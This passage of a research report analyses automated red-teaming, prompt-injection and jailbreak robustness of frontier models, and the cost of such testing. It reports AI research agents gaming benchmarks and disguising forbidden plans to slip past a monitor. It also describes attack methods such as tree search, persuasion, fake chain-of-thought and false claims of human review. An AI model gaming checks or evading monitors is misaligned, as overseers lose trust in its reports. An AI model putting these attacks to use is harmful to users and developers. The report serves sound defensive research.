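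The main study's check on general ability was looser. It tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following with 200 or 300 questions each, and rejected a method only if the drop was larger than chance could explain, roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in the prompt injection, deception, jailbreak, privacy and hallucination runs. This makes the prompt injection result harder to interpret, because a model that follows instructions less reliably may also obey fewer planted ones. The first version of the paper said the methods preserved general capability. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says "largely preserving" and drops "reliably" from the title.

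Among methods that passed the checks, a higher benchmark ranking did not always mean a better audit result. The researchers used Petri to audit four methods from different points in the deception ranking, with lower scores being better. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7, so the agents' later progress on the benchmarks brought no measurable improvement in the audit. For prompt injection, a mid-ranking method cut the audit score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner cut it only slightly further, to 2.1. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer might benefit from stopping the search early and using the time for different tests.

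A review of 1,601 attempts by the agents found 39 cases of cheating. In 26 of them, the agent reran an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported method. The monitors were also Claude models, so they may share the agents' blind spots. They relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which Anthropic warns may not reveal future models' intentions.

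The hidden benchmarks and Petri protect against a repair that works only on familiar questions. They protect less well against a repair that is too narrow, because the researchers chose them to test the same underlying problem as the visible benchmarks. For deception, that problem was lying under pressure, so a model could pass and still lie when instructed to, which the researchers regard as a separate mechanism. Both kinds of test would probably also miss failures that are very rare or that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

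In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn of the danger on a larger scale. Automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers would then trust a model they had failed to align. They are most concerned about work whose results are hard to judge. Chen and colleagues considered their setting safer, and first wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the revised paper, they wrote "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" instead, which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks after inspecting roughly 25 questions and 25 model answers from each.

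## Whether hardened models resist other attackers

Most of OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 come from tests against GPT-Red, the attacker used to train it. A model can do well on these tests because it has learned to ignore planted instructions in general, or only because it has learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use (overfitting to the attacker). GPT-Red's success rate would be low either way, so to tell the two apart, developers need to test the model against attackers it has not trained against, preferably ones that can adapt to it.

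### The precedent from image recognition

Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers, where many teams proposed defences against altered pictures. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke these defences, even those published at leading conferences. Training on attacks often failed too. Classifiers trained on distortions that were prepared in advance, or made with a weak method, failed against attacks designed to beat them, as did the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step attacks.

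Repeating the search for the most damaging distortion at every stage of training worked better, but it made models robust only to the types of attack that the search covered. For example, a classifier trained on faint changes to individual pixels won't necessarily recognise a rotated picture.

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Automated attacks on image classifiers take little compute and break defences far more reliably than any person could, so a classifier that survives them has passed a demanding test. In 2025 there was no equivalent for language models. Automated attacks were slow and took a lot of compute, and expert humans routinely outperformed them. GPT-Red is much stronger than those attacks, but nobody knows how close it comes to the strongest possible attack, so a good score against it is less reassuring than a good score against the standard image attacks.

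### GPT-5.6 on attacks it had not seen

Wallace and colleagues kept the stronger half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks out of GPT-5.6's training. They also held out one dataset from each area of work, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs in a software project. GPT-5.6's resistance to the held-out material rose during training. It ended above 50% in every test and reached 89% in the best one.

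The coding result is the most informative because the model had to apply what it learned from other work to unfamiliar tools, where memorised scenarios would not have helped it much. Between 11% and almost half of the attacks still worked, but these rates overstate the average danger because the researchers chose attacks that had succeeded before. GPT-Red apparently wrote all of the attacks, so the tests are good evidence that GPT-5.6's resistance extends to new settings, but they provide little evidence about new attackers.

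Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written for Gray Swan's 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, which resisted them all. The grader recorded one success, but human inspection showed that this was an error.

GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded attack by hundreds of people in the competition, but those people were attacking the models of late 2025. They revised their attacks until something worked on those models, and none of them saw how GPT-5.6 responds. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the same competition's scenarios and could revise its drafts, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded. New attempts by people on GPT-5.6 would be much better evidence of how well it resists human attackers, but OpenAI's paper includes none.

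### Replayed and adaptive attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind has measured how misleading a replay can be. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to resist planted instructions to send a user's private information to an attacker. DeepMind used several automated attackers to produce many thousands of successful attacks on simulated conversations, and trained the model on examples of the right response.

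They then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved tools that were not in the training material. The attacks worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

Next, they let three of the automated attackers develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The goal was to steal a passport number through an email or a calendar event. TAP and Actor-Critic write in ordinary language, while Beam Search produces random-looking text. The table shows the share of test conversations in which each attacker's planted text worked.

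| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training lowered the attack success rate by 47 percentage points on average. It almost completely stopped the random-looking attacks, but TAP still succeeded in nearly 95% of the calendar conversations. TAP may have done so much better there because the training material included the email tool but not the calendar tool. TAP had also helped produce that material, so even an attacker that a model has trained on can beat it again by starting afresh on the new model. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

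They also found that models that are better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, and think that Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably offset some of the benefit of its training. When they followed the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no such training, so the warning probably accounts for most of the drop. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

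OpenAI's figure of just under 4% for GPT-5.6 comes from a test in which GPT-Red could query the model and adapt its attacks, which avoids the main flaw of a replay. But GPT-Red never trained against GPT-5.6, whereas an outsider can train an attacker against the released model.

### Twelve defences that adaptive attackers broke

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the broadest study of what happens when the attacker adapts. Its authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, and its first author, Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper. They tested 12 published defences, using the attack method that seemed most likely to beat each one. The automated methods all repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them and improved on the promising ones. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded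 more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the defences had trained a model on attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. For one of these, MetaSecAlign, the reported attack success rate was 2% on a standard set of recorded prompt injections, but an automated search succeeded 96% of the time. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat the second, Circuit Breakers, which protects against jailbreaks, on every request. The same method beat the third, StruQ, in every case tested.

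The detector Data Sentinel is a closer parallel to self-play because its developers trained it to withstand attackers who adapt. The reinforcement learning attacker still got past it in every case. Training against an adapting opponent is evidently not enough by itself, at least at the scale of an academic project.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people with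 different ideas.

These results do not show that training on GPT-Red's scale will fail. Most of the defences were small research projects, and the attackers often had a good deal of information about them. The reinforcement learning attacker had access to the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked. With full details of a defence called MELON, the automated search beat it 95% of the time, compared with 76% when it had no information about the defence. OpenAI has not published its training recipe in such detail.

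GPT-5 Mini, a commercial model, resisted every attack in the recorded set with no added defence, but the automated search beat it in 75% of cases, typically after about 58 queries. GPT-5.6 could have a similar weakness despite its perfect score on recorded human attacks.

Safety classifiers can have the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that an automated method beat classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

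### Claude models and four kinds of attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that a model's resistance can also depend heavily on the kind of attack. Franco used open models to attack three Anthropic models, trying to get them to help with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco first tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1.

The attacks fell into four families. In tree search, the attacker explores many versions of a request and drops the weak ones. In iterative refinement, the attacker rewrites a request in response to each refusal. In persuasion, the attacker words the request to seem more acceptable and presents it once, with no feedback from the model. In static disguise, the attacker applies a fixed change, such as a code or a role-play template. Each percentage in the table is the share of attempts that produced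 a harmful answer, with a whole tree search or series of refinements counted as one attempt.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguise | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Fable 5's failure rate is more than 100 times higher under tree search than the 0.04% a developer would report after testing only with static disguises. Successful searches usually needed only one or two rounds of refinement, so an attacker would not need to be patient to exploit this weakness.

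Models that became more resistant to one family of attacks did not necessarily become more resistant to another. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of persuasion attacks rose 18-fold, while that of tree search attacks less than doubled. On requests that endanger children, the success rate of tree search fell by about half. The models also had different weak subjects. Opus 4.8 did worst on technical requests such as phishing and ransomware, Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 on misinformation.

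Part of Fable 5's lead came from empty replies, which cannot be harmful. It answered only 56.1% of the tree search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded at similar rates on all three models (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1), but persuasion success rates still differed (3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1).

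Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a different, possibly stronger attacker model, which could explain part of the increase. But a stronger attacker should have produced an increase in every category, and child safety showed a decrease. The iterative refinement tests covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories of harm for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so the two rates in that row are not directly comparable.

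The results also depend on the judges. An earlier version of the study used a panel of three models, one of which confirmed almost every suspected jailbreak, so it filtered out few mistakes. The revised version uses five models from different companies and counts a jailbreak only if four agree. Fable 5 has the lowest failure rate under any voting rule. Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 4.8 if three or more judges must agree, but slightly better if one or two votes are enough. Humans have not checked the verdicts on a large scale, and the tests did not include the extra safeguards in finished products.

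These results show why a success rate from one kind of attack is a poor guide to a model's resistance to others. They do not test whether training on automated attacks works, because they are jailbreak results and the study does not establish how Anthropic trained each model.

### Outside attackers against GPT-5.6

After OpenAI published its results, TechRepublic pointed out that they came from the company's own evaluation framework and that independent testing was still needed. Yin, Jin and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University and Purdue University provided some independent testing in *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026). They trained a small open model, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, to attack other models by writing indirect prompt injections. They tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attack cases in shopping, software work and daily life. The attacker had access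 to the defender's replies but not to its internal workings or the probabilities it assigned to words.

At first GPT-5.6 looked invulnerable. The team used two established methods to train attackers directly against Luna and Terra, the two smaller versions, and neither attacker succeeded even once. With every attempt earning the same reward, the attackers had nothing to learn from. They write attacks in groups of *K*, and a group is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. If each attack works with probability *s*, the chance of that is

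1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

If each attack has a 10% chance of success, about 65% of groups of ten contain at least one success the attacker can learn from. At 0.01%, only about one group in 1,000 does, so the attacker learns almost nothing. Yin and colleagues solved this by letting the attacker practise on weaker models first, though the results depended heavily on which models they chose. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of ten attacks worked.

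| Attacker's training | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the target | 0% | 0% |
| Poorly chosen practice models | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Well-chosen practice models | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Every row used the same defenders. A tester who stopped after the first row would have concluded that GPT-5.6 was completely robust to these attacks, but the attacker in that row had not yet learned how to start one.

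OpenAI found that 2.94% of GPT-Red's indirect injections worked on Luna, but in the outside test, 69.6% of the small attacker's single attempts did. The models also ranked differently in the two tests. In OpenAI's test, Luna was slightly more robust than Terra, and Terra slightly more robust than Sol, the largest version. In the outside test, Luna was by far the least robust and Sol was the most robust, with a reported attack success rate of 7.3%.

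Several differences between the tests could explain this. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker against Luna and Terra, whereas GPT-Red had trained only against older models. They ran the defenders at a medium level of reasoning, while OpenAI used roughly the high setting. The tasks and the grading differed too. Their attacker had also trained on part of the benchmark, although it succeeded against Luna within ten attempts just as often on the daily-life tasks, which it had not trained on. Running GPT-Red on AgentDyn, or the small attacker on OpenAI's scenarios, would show which differences matter. Until someone does this, OpenAI's figures for the two smaller versions do not reliably show how well they will resist a determined outsider. The outside evidence for Sol is much more favourable.

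Terra's failures were concentrated in certain cases. Single attempts against it succeeded 18.3% of the time. If every attempt had independently had that chance, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded in about 87% of cases, but the actual figure was 45%. Terra therefore seems to resist some kinds of attack reliably and to be weak against others.

The attacker also did well against models it had never trained against. After training against Terra, it succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI's next generation, and in 35.5% against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Further training against Muse Spark raised its success rate on that model to 82.3%. The GPT-6 Luna result may not apply to the flagship model, Astra, since Luna and Sol differed so much in the previous generation.

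*INFUSE* (October 2026) benchmarks older OpenAI models. A language model judged that indirect injections had compromised 26.3% of GPT-5's runs and 12.6% of GPT-5.4's. OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners in training GPT-5.4, so the drop is consistent with that training also protecting against other people's attacks. But GPT-5-Nano, a small model that predates this training, had a lower rate than either, at 8.4%. Low rates can have causes other than resistance to attacks. A weaker model may fail to carry out the attacker's instructions for the same reason that it fails at the user's, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2% because a spending limit cut its runs short.

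### Shared ancestry

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used it to train and test GPT-5.6. GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 probably have much in common, since a developer's successive models tend to share training data and methods. As a result, there may be kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try and that GPT-5.6 has not learned to resist.

The failed attackers in Yin and colleagues' study show how this could happen. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the attacker already tries occasionally. If GPT-5.5 almost never writes a certain kind of text, GPT-Red will rarely try it as an attack or be rewarded for it. GPT-5.6 may have had equally little practice with such text. It would then score very well against GPT-Red, but the weakness would remain until a different attacker exposed it.

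The idea that GPT-Red shares blind spots with GPT-5.6 is an inference from its documented origin. Nobody has published an attack that beats GPT-5.6 by exploiting a weakness the two models share. The outside results are consistent with shared blind spots, since the small attacker came from a different family of models, but that attacker had also trained on its targets, which would explain its success just as well. Coming from the same family as the defender can even make an attacker stronger. The fake chain of thought attack imitates the defender's reasoning, which a related model is well placed to do convincingly.

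The varied defenders in GPT-Red's training partly address this problem, but the ones Wallace and colleagues name are all OpenAI models. Their variety makes GPT-Red less likely to rely on one model's quirks, but does less to keep it from relying on weaknesses common to OpenAI's models. Adding attackers and defenders from other developers would help, but might not fully solve the problem, because the small attacker succeeded against several companies' models, which suggests that some weaknesses are common across the industry.

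People are a more independent check, because they do not learn to write attacks the way a model does. In Anthropic's comparison, human testers used 18 kinds of attack that did not appear in Anvil's sample. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 says that four private red-teaming organisations tested the model for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They combined human expertise with automated methods, and OpenAI addressed their findings before release. Penligent notes that fixing the reported attacks does not prove that all their variants fail.

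OpenAI could test for shared blind spots directly. GPT-Red has already attacked GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's copy of the Gray Swan scenarios. OpenAI could invite people, and attackers built on other developers' models, to attack the same version of GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios with the same number of tries. If they succeeded mainly where GPT-Red had, shared blind spots would be a minor concern. If they often succeeded where it had failed, GPT-Red's low success rates would be partly due to attacks it had never learned to try.

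## What the work costs and what it returns

OpenAI would learn more about GPT-5.6's weaknesses by inviting more people and outside models to attack it. But OpenAI could instead spend the money on a stronger attacker, on watching for misuse, or on limiting what its agents can do. The most cost-effective option prevents the most harm per dollar. Developers rarely publish direct measurements of this, so most available figures are indirect.

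### Harm avoided per dollar

Finding a weakness is worth more if someone would probably have exploited it, if the damage would have been large, and if the developer can repair it. For a round of testing that uncovers several weaknesses, the harm avoided per dollar is

Σ (*p* × *h* × *f*) / *C*

For each weakness, *p* is the chance that someone would have exploited it, *h* is the harm this would have done, and *f* is the share of that harm the repair prevents. *C* is the total cost of finding, checking and repairing the weaknesses. If a weakness has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage, and a repair would prevent half of it, the repair is worth $50,000. A full account would also subtract any harm the repair does, such as making the model refuse legitimate medical questions.

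Nobody knows *p* or *h* with any precision for most weaknesses in a language model. A company might use past cases to estimate them for stolen passwords, but there are hardly any past cases of AI helping someone make a biological weapon. Ryan reports that Anthropic wants safety evaluations to measure whether a model's answers make harm more or less likely. In practice, developers mostly report figures that are easier to collect.

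| Reported figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Findings per hour | How serious the findings are, how many are duplicates, and the cost of running the models |
| Requests to the first finding | Labour, the cost of building the attacker, and everything found later |
| Fall in attack success rate | How many people attack, how much harm a success does, and whether attackers adapt |

Findings differ in value, so counting them is a poor way to measure what the work returns. Anthropic points out that some jailbreaks unlock only minor bad behaviour while others make a model much more dangerous, and that developers and governments have no agreed scale for ranking them. For example, government testers reported two findings to Anthropic that would count equally but had very different consequences. One was that an attacker could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a person had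 already reviewed the material, which Anthropic patched. The other was a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of only blocking that one attack.

### Hours and requests

智东西 reports Anthropic's own figures for how much work people and Anvil did in three areas.

| Area | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards | 430 hours over more than seven weeks, with a severe jailbreak on one of eight questions | 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that yielded significant harmful information |
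| Cybersecurity safeguards | Over 225 hours and 42,000 requests by two expert teams, with no universal jailbreak | 0.5 to 3.5 hours to the first success on a task |
| Hidden reasoning | Over 27 hours and about 102,200 requests to the first substantial leak | 435 requests to the first substantial leak |

The hours in the biology row measure different things. The 430 hours are the testers' combined working time, while Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time, during which many copies of Claude worked in parallel. If 50 copies ran for 48 hours, they would have done 2,400 hours of work. Elapsed time matters most when a developer has only a few days before a release, but it is a poor measure of cost. The figures in the cybersecurity row aren't directly comparable either, because a universal jailbreak is much harder to find than one that works on a single task.

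Only the hidden-reasoning figures measure the same thing for both sides, and they give the most striking ratio, 235 to 1. But the experts sent 102,200 requests in 27 hours, about one per second, so they must have used their own programs to send most of them. The ratio therefore partly compares Anvil with simpler automation.

The number of requests needed for a first success also depends on luck. By the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 tasks. It therefore averaged at most 2,700 requests per successful task, about six times the 435 it needed for the first. That average is still a good result, and it is a better guide to how many requests a long search takes. Over the whole exercise, the experts sent about 2.04 million requests and Anvil sent about 132,000.

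Later tests can reuse what earlier ones found. Anthropic built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. With the library, Anthropic can compare two versions of its safeguards in three hours instead of about a day and still rank them in the same order of strength. This saves time only when testing known strategies, so finding new ones still requires a full search.

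### What one finding costs

The hidden-reasoning figures allow a rough estimate in dollars. Suppose an expert costs $150 an hour, the rate for a human researcher in Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*. Suppose each request costs $0.04 for an automated attacker to write and another $0.04 for the defender to process. The $0.04 is an illustration, not a published price, and real requests vary widely in length.

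The experts' first leak then cost 27 × $150 in labour and 102,200 × $0.04 in model use, for a total of $8,138. Anvil's first leak cost 435 × $0.08, or about $35.

This leaves out the cost of building the attacker. If that is a fixed sum *F*, the developer recovers it after

*n* = *F* / (human cost per finding − automated cost per finding)

findings. For an attacker that costs $10 million to build, *n* is $10,000,000 / $8,103, or about 1,230. The table shows how the answer changes if someone has to spend two hours checking each finding, at $300, and if only some of the automated findings turn out to be both new and serious.

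| Assumption | Human cost per useful finding | Automated cost per useful finding | Findings needed to recover $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First leak, no checking | $8,138 | $35 | 1,234 |
| Anvil's average instead of its first leak | $8,138 | $215 | 1,262 |
| First leak, $300 to check each finding | $8,438 | $335 | 1,234 |
| Same, but 1 in 10 automated findings is useful | $8,438 | $3,348 | 1,965 |
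| Same, but 1 in 50 automated findings is useful | $8,438 | $16,740 | Never |

The price of Anvil's requests hardly affects the result. Checking becomes the main expense once most findings are duplicates or trivial. In the fourth row, checking about 19,650 findings to get 1,965 useful ones costs the developer $5.9 million. If fewer than about 1 in 25 automated findings is useful, each useful one costs more than a human finding, even if building the attacker cost nothing.

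Anthropic has faced the checking problem in software security, where its Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown flaws. TechSpot's *Anthropic unveils new powerful AI that finds software flaws* describes managing the reports as the harder part. Anthropic built a system to sort them and agrees with the volunteers who maintain the affected programs on a pace that won't overwhelm them. Jailbreak reports go to the developer's own staff, who can group similar ones, but someone still has to decide which are serious.

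The table counts every human finding as useful, which biases it against automation. Anthropic disallowed nine of the 11 successes that its cybersecurity experts reported. However, recovering $10 million would take 1,234 findings, and that many may not exist. Claude sorted the attacks on Anthropic's biological safeguards into only 54 classes, so if only a new class counts as a finding, no attacker could recover that sum in that area alone.

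Human testing can also cost much less than $150 an hour. In a public challenge described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak a protected model, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes to the four who passed all eight levels. The prizes averaged about $15 per hour of work because most participants earned nothing. At this rate, the experts' first leak would have cost about $4,500, and the attacker would need about 2,240 findings to recover its cost.

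Gray Swan's competition paid $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks from about 272,000 attempts. Including $0.04 of model use per attempt, each success cost about $6, compared with $35 for Anvil. The $6 excludes Gray Swan's running costs and the participants' unpaid time, and the models were far easier to beat than Anthropic's safeguards. The cost of a finding depends on how hard the target is to beat, so developers can't compare two testing programmes on price unless both attack the same target.

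### GPT-Red's fixed cost

The $10 million is an example, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figure for GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues say that training it took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model, and call it the largest safety training run ever documented, but they give no price. MIT Technology Review reports that the team worked on it for more than a year. If all 18 people named on the paper had worked on it full-time for a year (2,000 hours each) at $150 an hour, their labour would have cost $5.4 million. Most of them probably had other work too, but computing power may well have cost more than staff. OpenAI would need about 12,300 findings to recover a total cost of $100 million under the first row's assumptions.

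OpenAI also has to keep paying because it plans to train even stronger attackers. The benefits of each attacker therefore have to justify its cost before the next one replaces it.

Cost per finding does not capture the whole value of GPT-Red, because OpenAI wanted its attacks as training material. An attack that resembles a hundred others is no use to a human reviewer but can still help train a model. It would be better to compare the harm that GPT-5.6's extra resistance prevents with the combined cost of GPT-Red and the additional training, but OpenAI has published neither figure.

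Anvil's fixed cost is probably much lower. Anthropic trains Claude for its customers anyway, so the main additional expense is the software that runs many copies of it and lets them test the classifier.

A developer with few customers has less reason to pay for an attacker like GPT-Red. Training the attacker costs the same whether the protected model has a thousand users or hundreds of millions, while the harm avoided grows with the number of users. Smaller developers can't use GPT-Red itself, because OpenAI will not release it, and OpenAI is confident that a copy would be weaker. "It's not a trivial thing that someone could easily do," Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review. Keeping it private makes sense, since criminals could use it as easily as other developers. But OpenAI has already paid most of the cost and could run GPT-Red on other companies'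 models without releasing it.

Smaller developers benefit indirectly when they build their products on GPT-5.6, which has already had this training. Those with their own models can copy the general method at a smaller scale. One of Liu and colleagues' self-play runs took only a few hours, and Yin and colleagues built an effective attacker from a 4-billion-parameter model. Using a leading commercial model as the attacker is harder because its safeguards are likely to block most sessions, as Anthropic found with Anvil.

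Repairs can be cheap for small models. Clubic puts the cost of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The gap is smaller for a whole project because the agents work longer. If the $4 covers everything one agent uses, a full run of five agents for 48 hours costs $960, while a person who takes all eight hours allowed for one idea costs $1,200. However, the agents produced a tested repair, while the person produced only a written proposal. The 15,000-fold saving that Anthropic claims for Sonnet 5's repair also shrinks once the cost of the search for it is included.

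### What an attack costs afterwards

Developers can also measure the return by how much harder an attack becomes. When Anthropic ran Anvil on cybersecurity tasks, most took between 100 and 1,000 messages with the defender's safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. The hardest set of tasks, which involves exploiting old flaws in the Chrome browser, averaged about 2,800 messages per task.

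The 28-fold figure compares safeguards with no safeguards. Anthropic measured the effect of further improvement by counting the requests Anvil needed before half of its test sessions had extracted a substantial amount of hidden reasoning.

| Model | Earlier classifier | Current classifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2,631 requests | 9,003 requests | 3.4-fold |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,254 requests | 3,764 requests | 3.0-fold |

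At $0.08 a request, the cost of the attack on Opus 5.5 rose from about $210 to $720. The extra $510 might deter a curious student, but it wouldn't deter a state or a criminal group that expects to earn thousands. Even a task that takes 10,000 messages would cost only $800 at that price.

These sums leave out other obstacles for outsiders. Outsiders would have to build an attacker as good as Anvil without access to the classifier's scores. They also risk losing their accounts, and a threefold increase in requests can make them much less likely to finish before that happens. Suppose that each request has a 0.1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The chance of completing 2,631 requests is then 0.999^2,631, or about 7%, and the chance of completing 9,003 is about 0.01%. Attackers can open new accounts and carry on with what they have learned, so the real effect is smaller. Still,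 a stronger classifier and monitoring for repeated attempts make each other more useful, because attackers who need more attempts have more chances of being caught.

Anthropic has one measure closer to harm, the rate at which real users extracted hidden reasoning. It fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. During the same work, the share of recorded attacks that succeeded in a replay fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. That is an improvement of about 80-fold, compared with about threefold in Anvil's tests and about 2.3-fold in real extraction on Opus 5. A developer that used only the replay would greatly overestimate the return on its spending.

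Anthropic does not credit Anvil with the whole fall in real extraction, because it made other improvements at the same time. The rates also depend on Anthropic recognising an extraction attempt, and they don't show how many people tried or what they did with the reasoning they obtained. Even so, they come closer to measuring harm avoided than any other published figure for either company's attacker.

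### Whether the gains compound

If OpenAI's flywheel works, safety spending will become more productive over time. Anvil offers some support for this, because it usually gets better, at almost no extra cost, when Anthropic improves Claude.

Successful attacks become rarer as models improve, which makes them more expensive to collect. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeed in just under 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, so each success takes about 25 attempts on average, or $2 at $0.08 per attempt. Its direct injections succeed in 0.05% of attempts, so each success takes about 2,000 attempts, or $160. Collecting 10,000 successful attacks to train the next model would cost about $20,000 with indirect injections and $1.6 million with direct ones.

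A better attacker can make up for this. If a new attacker succeeds *a* times as often as the old one against the same defender, and a new defender cuts any attacker's success rate by a factor of *d*, the cost of each success is multiplied by *d*/*a*. If the new defender fails one-sixth as often as the old one, as GPT-5.6 did on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, *d* is 6, so *a* must also be 6 to keep the cost the same. If *a* is only 2, each success costs three times as much.

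Wallace and colleagues provide a little evidence on *d*. They replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models it had not trained against, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models. They don't report *a*, so outsiders can't work out whether the cost per success is rising or falling.

A higher cost per successful attack might still be worth paying, because rare attacks are more likely to expose weaknesses that earlier training missed. The self-improvement cycle works if a fixed budget prevents more harm in each generation than in the one before. It could stop working even while attack success rates continue to fall, if each further drop costs more than the last.

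Outsiders' attacker models are improving too. If everyone's models get better at the same pace, a developer may have to spend more every year just to keep its lead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports a sign of this in ordinary software. As models become more capable, Anthropic more often sees different finders discover the same flaw independently. It no longer expects serious flaws to stay private for months, so from January 2027 it will publish them 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90.

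If the same is true of jailbreaks, more of the developer's own findings will be duplicates, which lowers the return on each additional search. But a weakness that an outsider would soon find has a higher *p*, so finding and fixing it early prevents more harm. The developer's main advantage is then that it can test a model before anyone else has access to it.

A large gap in ability between the developer's models and an outsider's would help protect that advantage, but not reliably. Yin and colleagues' small attacker beat GPT-5.6 Luna in most cases after practising on it, though it did much worse against Sol. Practice on the target can evidently make up for a good deal of missing ability. Developers can limit repeated attempts to make such practice slower and riskier, and doing so costs much less than training a new attacker.

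### Other uses of the money

In May 2025, Anthropic listed six kinds of protection in its plan for guarding against the misuse of its more dangerous models: real-time classifiers, after-the-fact monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks. Automated attackers help mainly with the classifiers and the response to jailbreaks, so spending on them leaves less money for the other protections.

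A bug bounty is cheap when nobody succeeds. Before its public challenge, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early classifier. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding one. At $150 an hour, the same work would have cost over $450,000. But a developer can't count on 3,000 hours of volunteer work for every new model, and people may lose interest if hardly anyone wins. A bounty therefore works better for finding unfamiliar kinds of attack than for testing every version of a safeguard.

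A classifier adds a cost every time someone uses the model, whereas training a model to resist attacks is a large one-time expense. The improved classifier that Anthropic described in February 2025 cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%. A company that spent $100 million a year on running its model would pay another $23.7 million a year. An earlier version cost more and refused too many harmless requests, and the cost may have fallen further since February 2025. Classifiers and GPT-Red are not full substitutes, because this classifier was built to stop jailbreaks and GPT-Red mostly produces prompt injections.

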